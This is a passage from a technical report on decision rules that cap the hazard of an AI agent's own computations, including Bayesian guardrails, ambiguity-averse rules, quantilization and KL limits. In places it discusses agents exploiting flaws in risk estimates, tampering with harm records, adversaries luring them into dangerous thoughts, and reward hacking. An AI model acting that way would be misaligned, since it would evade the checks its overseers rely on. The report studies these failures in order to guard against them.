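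If the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can bound the probability that each possible action causes harm. For each action, it finds the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm, and uses that theory's prediction as the bound. After enough observations, the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough.

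An agent whose choices affect what it observes needs a different bound. Let P(*i**) be the prior probability of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for all proposed actions:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over theories *i* of [posterior(*i*) × P(harm | *i*)] / (δ × P(*i**))

This is often useless. If δ and P(*i**) are both 0.01, the division multiplies everything by 10,000, so even a hazard of 0.0001 under a well-supported theory becomes 1.

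A stronger version removes the division. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the one in conditional value at risk.) If α is less than δ × P(*i**), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over the theories kept of P(harm | *i*)

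For A above, the guardrail would keep the theory that gives a hazard of 0.01 if α were below about 0.05. With the threshold set at A's break-even hazard of 0.002, the guardrail would reject A, while one that used the average hazard of 0.001 would allow it.

The advantage of this bound over most of the rules so far is that it covers every possible action at once, provided only that the true theory stays in the set. An agent that searches thousands of computations for one that looks safe then cannot find one whose bound is too low. The optimizer's curse is therefore not a problem, as long as the guardrail calculates the bound exactly.

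Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a single reward is too high. The agent plays for up to 25 rounds and doesn't know which features of an arm lead to high rewards. With α close to 0, the guardrail based on the cautious bound rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the average prediction, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. However, only the cautious bound has a guarantee.

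The data may also record harm incorrectly. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. No evidence can distinguish them until the records fail, and then the evidence will favour the second theory, which is the wrong one for safety. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as a harm, the guardrail can reject the action that would cause that failure. This would help with a computation that might corrupt the agent's memory of what went wrong, but less with simulated suffering, which nobody can record.

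### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Both Bayesian guarantees require the true theory to have a positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing but the data are independent, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. Closeness here means how well a theory predicts the observations as a whole, so a theory can predict almost everything correctly and still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

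Suppose C's true hazard is 0.0004, but the agent considers only hazards of 0 and 0.01, which it thinks equally likely. After 1,000 harmless runs, the probability it gives to 0.01 has fallen to about 0.00004. A guardrail with α = 0.0001 drops that hypothesis, and the upper bound on C's hazard becomes zero. The chance of seeing 1,000 harmless runs at the true hazard is about 67%, so the agent will probably make this error. If the agent had begun with 0.0004 as a third, equally likely hypothesis, that hypothesis would still have a probability of about 40%, and the bound would be correct.

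Adding more hypotheses makes it more likely that one of them is true, but it also leaves less prior probability for each. The agent then needs a smaller α or a higher β to keep the same guarantee, which makes it more cautious about everything else. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over. This works only if safe experience is informative about the dangerous cases.

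A robust budget degrades more gradually than the Bayesian guardrail in the last example when the true hazard model lies outside the set of plausible models. If C's true hazard were 0.001 instead of at most 0.0004, the policy that always runs B and runs C with probability 0.75 would have a hazard of up to 0.00095, a little under twice the limit. The Bayesian guardrail would place no limit on how often the agent ran C.

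Even with the right hypotheses, a real system would have to approximate these bounds. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for cautious theories, and they list the resulting errors among the open problems. The agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit mistakes in the risk estimate. The bound would then no longer hold for every action at once, and the optimizer's curse would apply again.

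## Ambiguity-averse rules for when to stop thinking

The robust budget limits hazard under every plausible model but does not weigh harm against gain. Decision theorists have developed rules that do weigh the two when the probabilities are in doubt.

Much of this work began with a choice described by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability of red in the second urn explains both preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below one half.

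Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that allows for such preferences, known as maxmin expected utility. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, write the value of an act *f* as

V(*f*) = min over *q* in Q of E_q[U(*f*)]

where Q is the set of probability distributions the agent considers. The agent picks the act with the highest V. If Q contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

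### Counting the worst hazard as a cost

In the three-computation example, only B has a positive net value at the top of its hazard range, so the agent runs only B, which has a worst-case value of 3. If the estimates are right, this caution reduces the expected net value from 9.5 to 3.5.

The maxmin rule still lets the agent accept a large hazard for a large enough gain. If A's gain were 60 instead of 10, A would be worth 60 − 50 = 10 in the worst case, and the agent would run it even though its hazard could be 0.01, which is 20 times the budget. An adversary can therefore get the agent to run a dangerous thought by making it look valuable enough, as with any rule that uses a fixed penalty per unit of hazard.

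The rule needs only a rough estimate of the loss, since the agent runs B and nothing else for any loss between 2,500 and 20,000. The upper bound on each computation's hazard matters more, but B's bound also has some room for error because B's break-even hazard is four times as high.

A stronger objection is that the rule ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose C's hazard is 0.0004 with a probability of 1% and otherwise zero. On average C is worth 0.98, almost its full gain, yet the maxmin agent values it at −1. A designer can avoid this only by leaving 0.0004 out of the set.

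### Softer rules

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005) lets the probability of each model count. The agent works out an act's expected utility under each hazard model, passes the result through a function φ that penalises low values, and averages:

V(*f*) = Σ over models *m* of μ(*m*) φ(E_m[U(*f*)])

Here μ(*m*) is the agent's probability that model *m* is right. If φ is a straight line, this reduces to expected utility. A concave φ makes the agent dislike acts that do badly under some models.

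A convenient choice is φ(*v*) = −exp(−*av*), where a higher *a* means more aversion to ambiguity. Suppose A's hazard is either 0.0005 or 0.01, so A is worth 7.5 or −40. The table gives the highest probability of the bad case at which the agent would still run A.

| Aversion *a* | Highest acceptable probability that A's hazard is 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0 (expected value) | 16% |
| 0.02 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 5% |
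| 0.1 | 1% |

As *a* grows, the rule approaches maxmin over every model with a positive probability. Raising *a* affects C much less, because little is at stake. If C's hazard has a 10% chance of being 0.0004 and is otherwise zero, the agent runs C as long as *a* is below about 2.2. So at most plausible settings the agent runs B and C and skips A. But the rule requires a value for *a* and a probability for each hazard model, and the lack of good probabilities was the reason for using a set of models.

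A penalty on distance requires less. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought ideas from robust control engineering into economics, start from a single reference model *q*. The agent considers every other model *p*, but a model counts for less the further it is from *q*:

V(*f*) = min over *p* of [E_p[U(*f*)] + λ R(*p*‖*q*)]

R is relative entropy, which measures how easily data could distinguish *p* from *q*. A low λ means the agent has little trust in its reference model. If *q* consists of the estimated hazards and λ is 4,000, the worst model raises A's hazard from 0.001 to about 0.0035. This lowers A's net value to about −7.4, but the penalty adds back about 7.5, so the total is close to zero. Below that λ, the agent gives up A.

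The rule handles C badly. The agent gives up B when λ falls below about 1,500, but it never gives up C, because the reference model assigns C zero hazard and any model that assigns it a positive hazard incurs an infinite penalty. An agent that greatly distrusted its estimates would therefore run only C, whose estimate is the least reliable.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci address this kind of problem in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, first circulated in 2020. They keep a whole set Q of models that the agent takes seriously, and measure the distance from the nearest one:

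V(*f*) = min over *p* of [E_p[U(*f*)] + λ × min over *q* in Q of R(*p*‖*q*)]

Models inside Q carry no penalty, so the agent is at least as cautious as under maxmin. It also guards against misspecification, where the truth lies outside Q. With λ at 5,000, B is worth 2.28 instead of 3, because B's hazard under the worst model is about 0.00054, well above its range. The agent still runs B and rejects A and C. It rejects B too when λ is below about 2,100, where the hazard under the worst model is ten times the top of B's range.

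Relative entropy is a sensible measure here because small hazards are hard to tell apart. If B's true hazard were 0.00054, the agent would need about 5,000 runs before the evidence favoured that figure over 0.0002 by an average factor of *e*, or 2.7. With fewer runs, it has little reason to be sure that its range is right. But if no model in Q allows a certain kind of harm, any model that does is infinitely far away, and the agent ignores the harm. Designers therefore still have to think of each kind of harm, although they don't have to get its probability right.

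### Planning backwards with several models

An agent that is thinking decides again after every result whether to continue. With a single model, it can solve this problem by planning backwards from the last step, which is known as backward induction. Riedel (2009), in *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*, extends this theory to agents that use the maxmin rule. Let X_t be the payoff from stopping at time *t* and T the last step. The value of the problem is then

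U_T = X_T

U_t = max{X_t, min over models P of E_P[U_{t+1}]}

with each expectation based on what the agent knows at time *t*. The agent should stop as soon as X_t equals U_t.

This works only if the set of models is time-consistent, meaning that for any two models in the set, the set also contains the model that follows one up to some point and the other after it. (This is equivalent to a form of the rectangularity discussed in the last section.) Riedel's *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (2007), a working paper on the same theory, gives an example of a set without this property. An agent can take a payoff *x* now or watch up to two moves, each up or down. After the first move, it can stop and get 3 if the move was up or 1 if it was down. If it waits for the second, it gets 6 if the two moves differ and nothing if they match. The agent has two models, one in which each move is up with probability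 1/3 and one in which that probability is 2/3.

Under both models, the moves differ with probability 4/9, so waiting to the end is worth 8/3. Backward induction gives a lower value. After an up move, the agent fears that another is likely, values waiting at 2, and stops for 3. After a down move, it fears another down move and again values waiting at 2, so it waits rather than stopping for 1. At the start it fears a down move, so it values continuing at 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 2 = 7/3. If *x* is 2.5, the agent stops at once, although waiting to the end is worth more under both models.

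Hazards can produce the same conflict. Suppose two computations together gain 8, but neither gains anything alone. One has a hazard of 0.001 and the other is harmless, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Running both has a total hazard of 0.001 either way, which subtracts 5 from the gain, so the plan is worth 3. An agent using backward induction first supposes that it has run one computation safely. It then assumes the worst, that the other is the dangerous one, and values continuing at 3. At the start, it assumes that the first is the dangerous one and subtracts another 5, which counts the same hazard twice. The result is −2, so the agent never starts.

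Adding the joined models removes the conflict, because the agent then allows for the possibility that both computations are dangerous. The plan is worth −2 from the start, and the agent has no reason to regret stopping. But to become consistent, the agent must discard its knowledge that only one of them is dangerous. That may be reasonable if the knowledge is unreliable, but discarding good knowledge is a real loss.

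Riedel also assumes that all the models agree about which events are impossible. C's range breaks this assumption because it includes a hazard of exactly zero, but replacing the zero with a very small number would satisfy it.

With a time-consistent set, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility under a single worst model. Which model is worst depends on the payoffs, but it is easy to find when changing the unknown quantity in one direction always makes things worse. For example, a driver who wants to park near a landing stage but doesn't know what proportion of spaces are free should assume the lowest plausible proportion. If that is one in a hundred, the driver should start looking 68 spaces away and take the first free one. If an agent is unsure only about how hazardous each step of thought is, the worst model has every hazard at its upper bound.

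### Fear of continuing and fear of acting

*Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2011) shows that ambiguity can make an agent stop either earlier or later, depending on whether the agent is more unsure about the payoff from continuing or the payoff from stopping.

The 2004 draft illustrates the first effect with an investor who can pay 145 for a project. The project is worth 100 now, and its value rises or falls by half in each of two periods. A payoff one period later counts for a fifth as much. After one rise, the project is worth 150, so investing gains 5. After a second rise, it would be worth 225, and investing would gain 80. If each rise has a probability of 1/2, waiting after the first rise is worth 0.2 × 1/2 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. If the investor thinks the probability could be either 1/2 or 1/4, waiting is worth only 4 in the worst case, so the investor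 invests after the first rise.

The draft proves that whenever the payoff from stopping is known, a larger set of models lowers the value of continuing and makes the agent stop earlier. In the extreme case where every distribution is possible, waiting has no option value.

The same thing happens in the prediction task from the start of the report. Suppose that each sample reduces the payoff by 0.01 and carries an estimated hazard of 0.0001, which might be as high as 0.002, and that the harm would reduce the payoff by 100. At the estimated hazard, the expected loss from each sample is 0.02. After the first sample, it is then worth taking a second, and a third if the first two disagree, because this plan adds 0.067 to the value of the prediction for an expected loss of 0.027. At the upper bound, the expected loss is 0.21 per sample and 0.28 for the plan, so the maxmin agent takes the first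 sample, which is worth 1/3, and stops.

The second effect appears when the agent is also unsure what stopping will bring. Miao and Wang consider a firm deciding whether to leave an industry. If what the firm could earn elsewhere becomes more ambiguous, while its doubts about its present business stay the same, the firm leaves later. Their investor may also delay investing if the project's future profits remain ambiguous after the purchase, because the ambiguity lowers the value of investing as well as the value of waiting.

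An agent can face both kinds of doubt. Suppose acting now might cause the serious harm because the agent has overlooked something, and running A first would remove this danger. The estimated chance of harm from acting now is 0.0005, but it could be as high as 0.01. As before, A's hazard is estimated at 0.001, with an upper bound of 0.01.

| What the agent is unsure about | Value of running A first | Value of acting now | Choice |
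|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hazard | 5 | −2.5 | Run A |
| The hazard of thinking | −40 | −2.5 | Act now |
| The hazard of acting | 5 | −50 | Run A |
| Both hazards | −40 | −50 | Run A |

In the last row, the agent runs a computation it would otherwise have rejected, only because it is just as unsure about the alternative. This result is sensitive to how much of the danger of acting A removes. If A removed only half, running it would be worth −65 in the worst case, and the agent would act now.

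An adversary could exploit this by giving the agent vague reasons to fear that acting now would be a disaster. This would widen the agent's range for acting, which can be enough to make it run A, even if the adversary neither hides A's hazard nor inflates A's gain. Designers who use a maxmin rule should therefore be as strict about what can widen the range for acting as about what can narrow the range for thinking. A safe default action with a known payoff would avoid much of the problem, but some situations offer none, such as when a doctor's patient cannot breathe.

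### How evidence can widen a range

Evidence usually narrows an agent's range of probabilities, but sometimes every possible result of an experiment would widen it. Pedersen and Wheeler call this dilation in *Demystifying Dilation*. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected value does not cover such cases, because it assumes a single probability distribution.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns, X and Y, that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is 1/2 however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1.

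Before betting, the agent can learn for free which urn the coin chose. If it is X, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X may hold any mix of black and white marbles. The bet could then be worth anything from −1 to 3, so a maxmin agent refuses it. The same happens if the urn is Y. The agent can foresee this, so it values learning at 0 and not learning at 1, and would pay any amount below 1 to avoid being told.

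A hazardous computation could have the same structure. Suppose it gains 10 and calls one of two subroutines, chosen by a fair coin. One subroutine has a hazard of 0.003 and the other has none, but the agent has no idea which. The overall hazard is 0.0015, so the computation is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. If the agent learns which subroutine the coin has chosen, the hazard could be anything from 0 to 0.003. In the worst case the computation is worth −5, so the agent stops. The agent would therefore give up as much as 2.5 to avoid learning which subroutine was chosen, even though learning this could not reveal anything bad.

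In Blau's dilemma, an agent avoids evidence because it reapplies a limit on harm that is not part of its objective. Here the agent already counts harm as a loss, so increasing that loss would not address the cause. Less aversion to ambiguity does help. If an agent with the smooth rule thinks each subroutine is equally likely to be the dangerous one, it would still run the computation after looking unless *a* were above about 0.096. Below that level, it has no reason to avoid the evidence.

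Pedersen and Wheeler point out that dilation cannot occur when the agent knows that the evidence and the event are stochastically independent, which means that learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged under every model. They argue that some of the most striking published examples only appear to involve independent events. Facts that the agent knows are irrelevant to a hazard therefore won't widen its range for that hazard. The range can widen when a fact clearly bears on the hazard but the agent can't tell in which direction, which is likely to be common when it examines an unfamiliar thought.

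### Permission to avoid evidence

Bradley and Steele treat this as a conflict between three claims: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, that an agent may rationally have a set of probabilities, and that every plausible rule for such an agent sometimes allows it to pay to avoid free evidence. They keep the last two and weaken the first, arguing that a rule may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but should never require it.

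They favour a rule that excludes an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set. To explain it, they compare the agent to a committee whose members each have one distribution. In the urn case, Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. Each would like to learn which urn the coin chose if they could then decide alone. But the committee decides together, and once its members learn which urn was chosen, they will disagree about whether to bet.

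Under the favoured rule, the committee may then either bet or not bet, so Mrs Black has to value learning without knowing whether a bet will follow. If the urn is X, she expects 3 from betting and 0 from not betting. If it is Y, she expects −1 from betting and 0 from not betting. Averaging over the coin toss gives four possible values for learning, which are −0.5, 0, 1 and 1.5. Paying δ not to learn is worth 1 − δ. Unless δ is above 1.5, this lies between the lowest and highest of the four values, so neither choice is clearly better and she may do either.

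Bradley and Steele prove that this holds generally. Whatever the evidence, the committee may choose the act that a given member thinks best. So one of that member's possible values for learning is the value of learning and then deciding alone, which by Good's theorem is at least as high as the value of not learning. No member can therefore be sure that learning is worse. Bradley and Steele also argue that no plausible rule can improve on this by never allowing free evidence to be avoided.

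The rule has a serious drawback for hazardous thought because it does not protect the agent against A. Under every plausible hazard, B is better than stopping, so the agent must run it. But A is worth between −40 and 7.5 and C between −1 and 1, so the agent may run either, both or neither.

If a designer has the agent break ties by the worst case when the rule leaves several options open, the agent can predict that it will refuse the bet after learning which urn the coin toss selected. Learning is then worth 0 to every member of the committee and not learning is worth 1, so the agent must again avoid the evidence. Bradley and Steele acknowledge that members would agree not to learn if they knew the committee would settle disagreements by maxmin. Their solution therefore depends on the agent not knowing how it will break ties, and an artificial agent that could read its own code might know.

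### Deferring to a better-informed self

Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, accepts that agents with sets of probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence but argues that they still value it. On this account, an agent values evidence if it defers to the opinions it would have after learning the evidence, as a patient defers to a doctor.

Dilation shows that an agent should not always adopt now whatever range of probabilities it knows it will have later, as the obvious version of deference would require. Suppose Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim is true, while you know nothing about the claim. He paints over both sides of the coin, then writes the truth on the heads side and the opposite on the tails side. Whichever message lands face up, your probability that the coin landed heads widens from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. You know this before the toss, but you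 should hardly give up your belief that the coin is fair.

Molinari proposes a weaker principle: supposing that your informed self finds a bet favourable under every distribution in its set, you should find it favourable too. He proves that agents who update each of their distributions in the standard way always satisfy this principle. When dilation leaves the informed self undecided, the principle doesn't apply, so it doesn't conflict with the belief that the coin is fair.

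The principle has an equivalent form that suggests a practical rule. Suppose a sealed option gives you a default act, unless you would definitely prefer the alternative once informed, in which case it gives you the alternative. If you might come to have that preference, you should strictly prefer the sealed option to the default. An agent following this rule would choose its default before looking at the evidence and depart from it only if the evidence made the alternative better under every model. In the subroutine example, the default would be to run the computation. Learning which subroutine the coin had chosen would leave the models in disagreement, so the agent would still run the computation and would have no reason to avoid looking. It would stop if it learned that the chosen subroutine was the dangerous one.

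This extends Molinari's result, which concerns choices between two acts and does not prescribe how to choose over time. The agent would also have to keep to its default even when departing from it would have a better worst case after updating. Supporters of maxmin may reject the starting point because, as Molinari notes, a maxmin agent may turn down a bet that is favourable under every distribution in its set if the alternative is certain. The principle depends on a notion of a favourable bet that may therefore not describe what such an agent would choose.

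### Keeping to the plan

Another reply is to let the agent plan its responses before it sees the evidence and then keep to them. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that more informative evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. More evidence makes more plans available, and an agent that picks the best from a larger set cannot do worse by its present standards. The argument requires only that an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed, so it covers maxmin and most other alternatives to expected utility.

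In the urn case, a maxmin agent's best plan is to bet no matter which urn the coin chooses, because that plan is worth 1 under every model. Learning then does no harm. In the subroutine example, the agent would plan to run the computation no matter which subroutine the coin chose, and would keep its 2.5.

Unlike a limit on the probability of harm that applies only in advance, the plan doesn't make the agent reckless. If the agent expects to learn whether a subroutine is dangerous, the best plan is to stop if it is, because the expected harm of 15 then exceeds the gain of 10. The agent proceeds only when the evidence doesn't settle whether the subroutine is dangerous.

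Planning ahead also helps agents with poor insight into their own evidence. Ye discusses a version of Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock with four positions, where a winning bet gains 40 cents and a losing bet loses 60. If the agent has an 80% chance of reading its evidence correctly and bets as its updated beliefs suggest, it loses 40 cents on average. If it plans to place the opposite bet, it gains 20 cents on average. An agent that knows how its reading of the evidence misleads it can avoid the loss by planning ahead, but not by deciding afresh after each glance.

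Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to keep to such a plan once one's preferences have changed. Ye takes no side, but notes that the answer may depend on whether an agent is a single person extended over time or a series of selves with separate interests. The doubt is strongest when the plan leads to something the agent now wants to avoid. In the subroutine example, the plan requires the agent to run a computation that it now values at −5 in the worst case. The agent can defend doing so on the grounds that nothing it has learned makes the danger more likely under all of its models, but this may not be enough if the earlier estimate of 0.0015 was itself uncertain.

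To meet Riedel's time-consistency condition, the agent would have to combine its models in a way that allows for both subroutines being dangerous. The hazard could then be 0.003 both before and after the agent looked, so it would stop either way. It would no longer have a reason to avoid evidence, but it would give up the 2.5. An agent with good grounds for believing that only one subroutine is dangerous does better by keeping to a plan. If those grounds are weak, stopping is safer.

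Designers can make the commitment binding for artificial agents. Ye mentions devices that carry out a plan without letting the agent deliberate again, and a program could store its plan before it begins a risky line of thought. The stored plan, like the record of the remaining hazard budget, would have to be kept where the agent cannot change it.

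## Drawing computations from a trusted distribution

Most of the rules so far need an estimate, or at least a range, for the hazard of each computation. Quantilization needs only the average hazard of some way of reasoning that the agent's designers already trust. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 workshop paper. According to the summary in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the agent ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent of some distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take.

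Taylor was writing about the actions of powerful AI systems, so applying the rule to thoughts extends it. Let P₀(*c*) be the probability that the trusted way of reasoning would run computation *c*. The agent ranks the computations by value, highest first, and goes down the list until the total probability under P₀ of those it has passed reaches a fraction *q*. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to P₀. If *q* is 1, the agent copies the trusted reasoning. As *q* approaches 0, it approaches an agent that always runs the most valuable computation on the list.

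### The bound and why no rule can beat it

Keeping only the top fraction *q* of a distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining computation by at most 1/*q*. If P(*c*) is the probability that the agent runs *c*, then

P(*c*) ≤ P₀(*c*)/*q* for every *c*

Now take any measure of harm that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by harm(*c*) and adding up over the computations gives

Σ P(*c*) harm(*c*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ P₀(*c*) harm(*c*)

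The agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted reasoning. If ordinary reasoning has an average hazard of 0.00005 and *q* is 0.1, the limit is 0.0005, which is exactly the hazard budget. Neither the agent nor its designers need to know which computations are dangerous. (Conditional value at risk uses the same kind of cap, but on how far the world may depart from the agent's model, not on how far the agent may depart from a trusted distribution.)

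Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best rule with this guarantee. Suppose another rule keeps expected harm within 1/*q* times the trusted level for every possible harm function. One such function assigns a harm of 1 to a single computation *c* and 0 to all the others, so the rule cannot run *c* with a probability above P₀(*c*)/*q*. The same cap applies to every computation. Quantilization gets the most value under these caps because it gives the best computation its full cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that knows something about which computations are harmful may be able to do better.

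### The example with a trusted source

Suppose that in the three-computation example, trusted reasoning runs exactly one computation, which is A 1% of the time, B 40% and C 59%. Its average estimated hazard is 0.00005. The table shows what happens as *q* falls. The guaranteed net value is the gain minus 5,000 times the limit on hazard.

| *q* | Chance of A, B and C | Gain | Hazard at the estimates | Limit on hazard | Guaranteed net value |
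|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1%, 40%, 59% | 2.29 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 2.04 |
| 0.41 | 2.4%, 97.6%, 0 | 4.15 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 3.54 |
| 0.1 | 10%, 90%, 0 | 4.6 | 0.00019 | 0.0005 | 2.1 |
| 0.02 | 50%, 50%, 0 | 7 | 0.00055 | 0.0025 | −5.5 |
| 0.01 | 100%, 0, 0 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.005 | −15 |

With *q* at 0.1, the agent gains twice as much as the trusted reasoning, and its hazard stays within the budget however the harm is distributed. If the trusted average really is 0.00005, A's hazard is at most 0.005, because A has 1% of the weight in that average. A tenth of 0.005 is 0.0005, so the agent stays within the budget even if A causes all the harm.

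*Another view of quantilizers* explains the last column as a worst-case choice. The agent may overestimate value, but only by a limited amount on average over the trusted distribution, and an adversary chooses which estimates are wrong. The choice with the best guaranteed value is then a quantilizer for some *q*, and the agent should do nothing if even that guarantee is negative. In the example, the best *q* is 0.41, and the agent nearly always runs B, as it did under the maxmin rule. But choosing *q* this way requires a figure for the loss, which isn't needed when only the hazard is limited.

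All of this depends on where the figure of 0.00005 comes from. If the designers calculated it from the three estimates, they are still relying on a hazard model and its errors. If every hazard were at the top of its range, the trusted average would be about 0.0004, and the agent's actual hazard at *q* = 0.1 would be about 0.0012, more than twice the budget. A long record of harmless reasoning would be better evidence, but the designers would need about 60,000 independent harmless runs to be 95% confident that the average was below 0.00005.

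### Where trust could come from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can confirm that any particular apple is good. The paper then raises the questions of where trusted distributions come from, how to estimate their expected error, and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

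When choosing a trusted distribution, the record that matters is how safe ordinary reasoning has been on the same kind of machine. There is a great deal of human reasoning, and very little of it has done serious harm merely by taking place, but a thought that is safe for a human may not be safe for a machine. Humans can wonder whether a statement is true without triggering a flaw in Coral's hardware, and a novelist who imagines someone in pain probably doesn't create a second mind that suffers.

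Given such a record, the rule protects well against Coral's adversary. If trusted reasoning would consider the dangerous statement once in a billion times, an agent with *q* = 0.1 considers it at most once in 100 million times, however relevant the adversary makes it look. The protection fails if the adversary can influence the trusted distribution, for instance by putting the statement in a document that any ordinary reasoner would read.

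How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment published by Forethought, a research organisation. A simple substitute that needs no new training is to draw ten computations from the trusted distribution and keep the most valuable. A computation can be kept only if it is among the ten, so its probability of being chosen is at most ten times P₀(*c*), and the same limit applies. In the example, this method gains 4.56, slightly less than the 4.6 gained by the exact rule.

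A language model has to run all ten lines of thought before anyone can rank them. Ten draws with an average hazard of 0.00005 have a total hazard of 0.0005, so the limit still holds with all ten counted. Each draw should run in a separate copy of the model, so that a line of thought that corrupts one copy can't affect the others.

### Ten steps in a row

The guarantee weakens when the agent applies the rule repeatedly. Suppose it draws each of ten steps with *q* = 0.1. If each step is harmful or harmless on its own, the limits on their hazards add up to 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005, ten times the budget. Ten steps of trusted reasoning would have a total hazard of 0.0005, which is the whole budget, so any selection for better steps would raise the limit above it.

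Harm that depends on the whole sequence is far worse, because the caps multiply:

P(*c*₁, …, *c*₁₀) ≤ P₀(*c*₁, …, *c*₁₀)/*q*¹⁰

Suppose a flaw is triggered only when each of ten successive steps falls in a particular tenth of the trusted distribution. Trusted reasoning would trigger it by accident once in 10 billion times. If an adversary makes the required step look the most valuable each time, the agent is certain to take all ten, which makes the flaw 10 billion times as likely to be triggered. No single step would look unusual. MIRI reports that Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

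The agent can avoid this by treating the ten steps as one choice and drawing a whole line of thought from the top tenth of trusted lines of thought. The factor is then 10, however many steps there are. But the agent has to rank complete lines of thought before it starts, and it can't use what it learns along the way to choose later steps better, except in ways that a trusted line of thought already would. Alternatively, it could keep choosing step by step but discard only the lowest-ranked fifth or so of ordinary reasoning at each step. This sets *q* at about 0.794, and since 0.794¹⁰ is about 0.1, the factor over ten steps is again about 10.

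Even the limit of 0.005 for separate harms has a hidden assumption. After several unusual steps, the agent may hold beliefs that trusted reasoning almost never reaches, and nobody knows the average hazard of the next step from there. For harms that add up, the linear program used for the hazard budget offers a remedy. Let ρ₀(*b*, *c*) be the expected number of times that trusted reasoning runs *c* while holding beliefs *b*, and add the constraint

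ρ(*b*, *c*) ≤ ρ₀(*b*, *c*)/*q* for every *b* and *c*

The agent's total expected harm is then at most 1/*q* times the trusted total, and the program is still linear. If harm depends on the combination of steps, the beliefs *b* would also have to include every earlier step, which would make the number of states enormous.

### Staying close only on average

Developers of language models already limit how far a model may depart from a reference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the model to produce answers that score highly on a learned reward, and subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The usual measure is relative entropy, also called KL divergence, which here is

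KL = Σ P(*c*) ln(P(*c*)/P₀(*c*))

The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of the ratio that quantilization caps, so a few ratios can be huge as long as the average stays low. Quantilization with *q* = 0.1 gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, in the simple case where the cut-off does not split a computation. A rule that only had to keep the divergence below 2.3 could do much more harm than quantilization. Rényi divergences lie between KL, which has order 1, and a cap on every ratio, which corresponds to infinite order. A higher order gives more weight to the largest ratios.

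Suppose the harmful computations together have a probability of 0.00005 in the reference distribution. The table gives the highest probability they could reach under each limit.

| Limit on departure from the reference | Highest probability of harm |
|---|---|
| No ratio above 10 | 0.0005 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 at most ln 10 | 0.021 |
| KL divergence at most ln 10 | 0.29 |

The last two figures are reached only if the harmful computations look like the best ones, which an adversary would try to arrange.

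*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) examines a related failure, which it calls catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the learned reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely high scores are too common, the average score can grow without limit even when the KL divergence is small, because the model only has to move a little probability to the most extreme scores. The paper proves that a limit on Rényi divergence prevents this, provided the tail shrinks at least as fast as a stretched exponential. This is an improvement for training on rewards, but knowing that the damage is finite isn't enough when the harm is irreversible, and the 0.021 in the table is still more than 40 times the budget.

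*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how an imperfect reward makes things worse under the usual KL penalty. It splits the reward into a true part *t* and a spurious part *s*. With a penalty weight λ, training changes the reference probabilities to

P(*c*) ∝ P₀(*c*) × exp((α*t*(*c*) + (1 − α)*s*(*c*))/λ)

where α is the share of the reward that is true. The spurious part therefore has its own multiplying effect, and in a two-answer example in the paper, training lowers the rate of acceptable answers although the reward had seemed predictive. Halving λ squares the multiplier. If a spurious bonus made a dangerous thought ten times likelier relative to a safe one, it would now make it 100 times likelier. Quantilization has a fixed ceiling, whatever the size of the bonus.

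### The cost of staying ordinary

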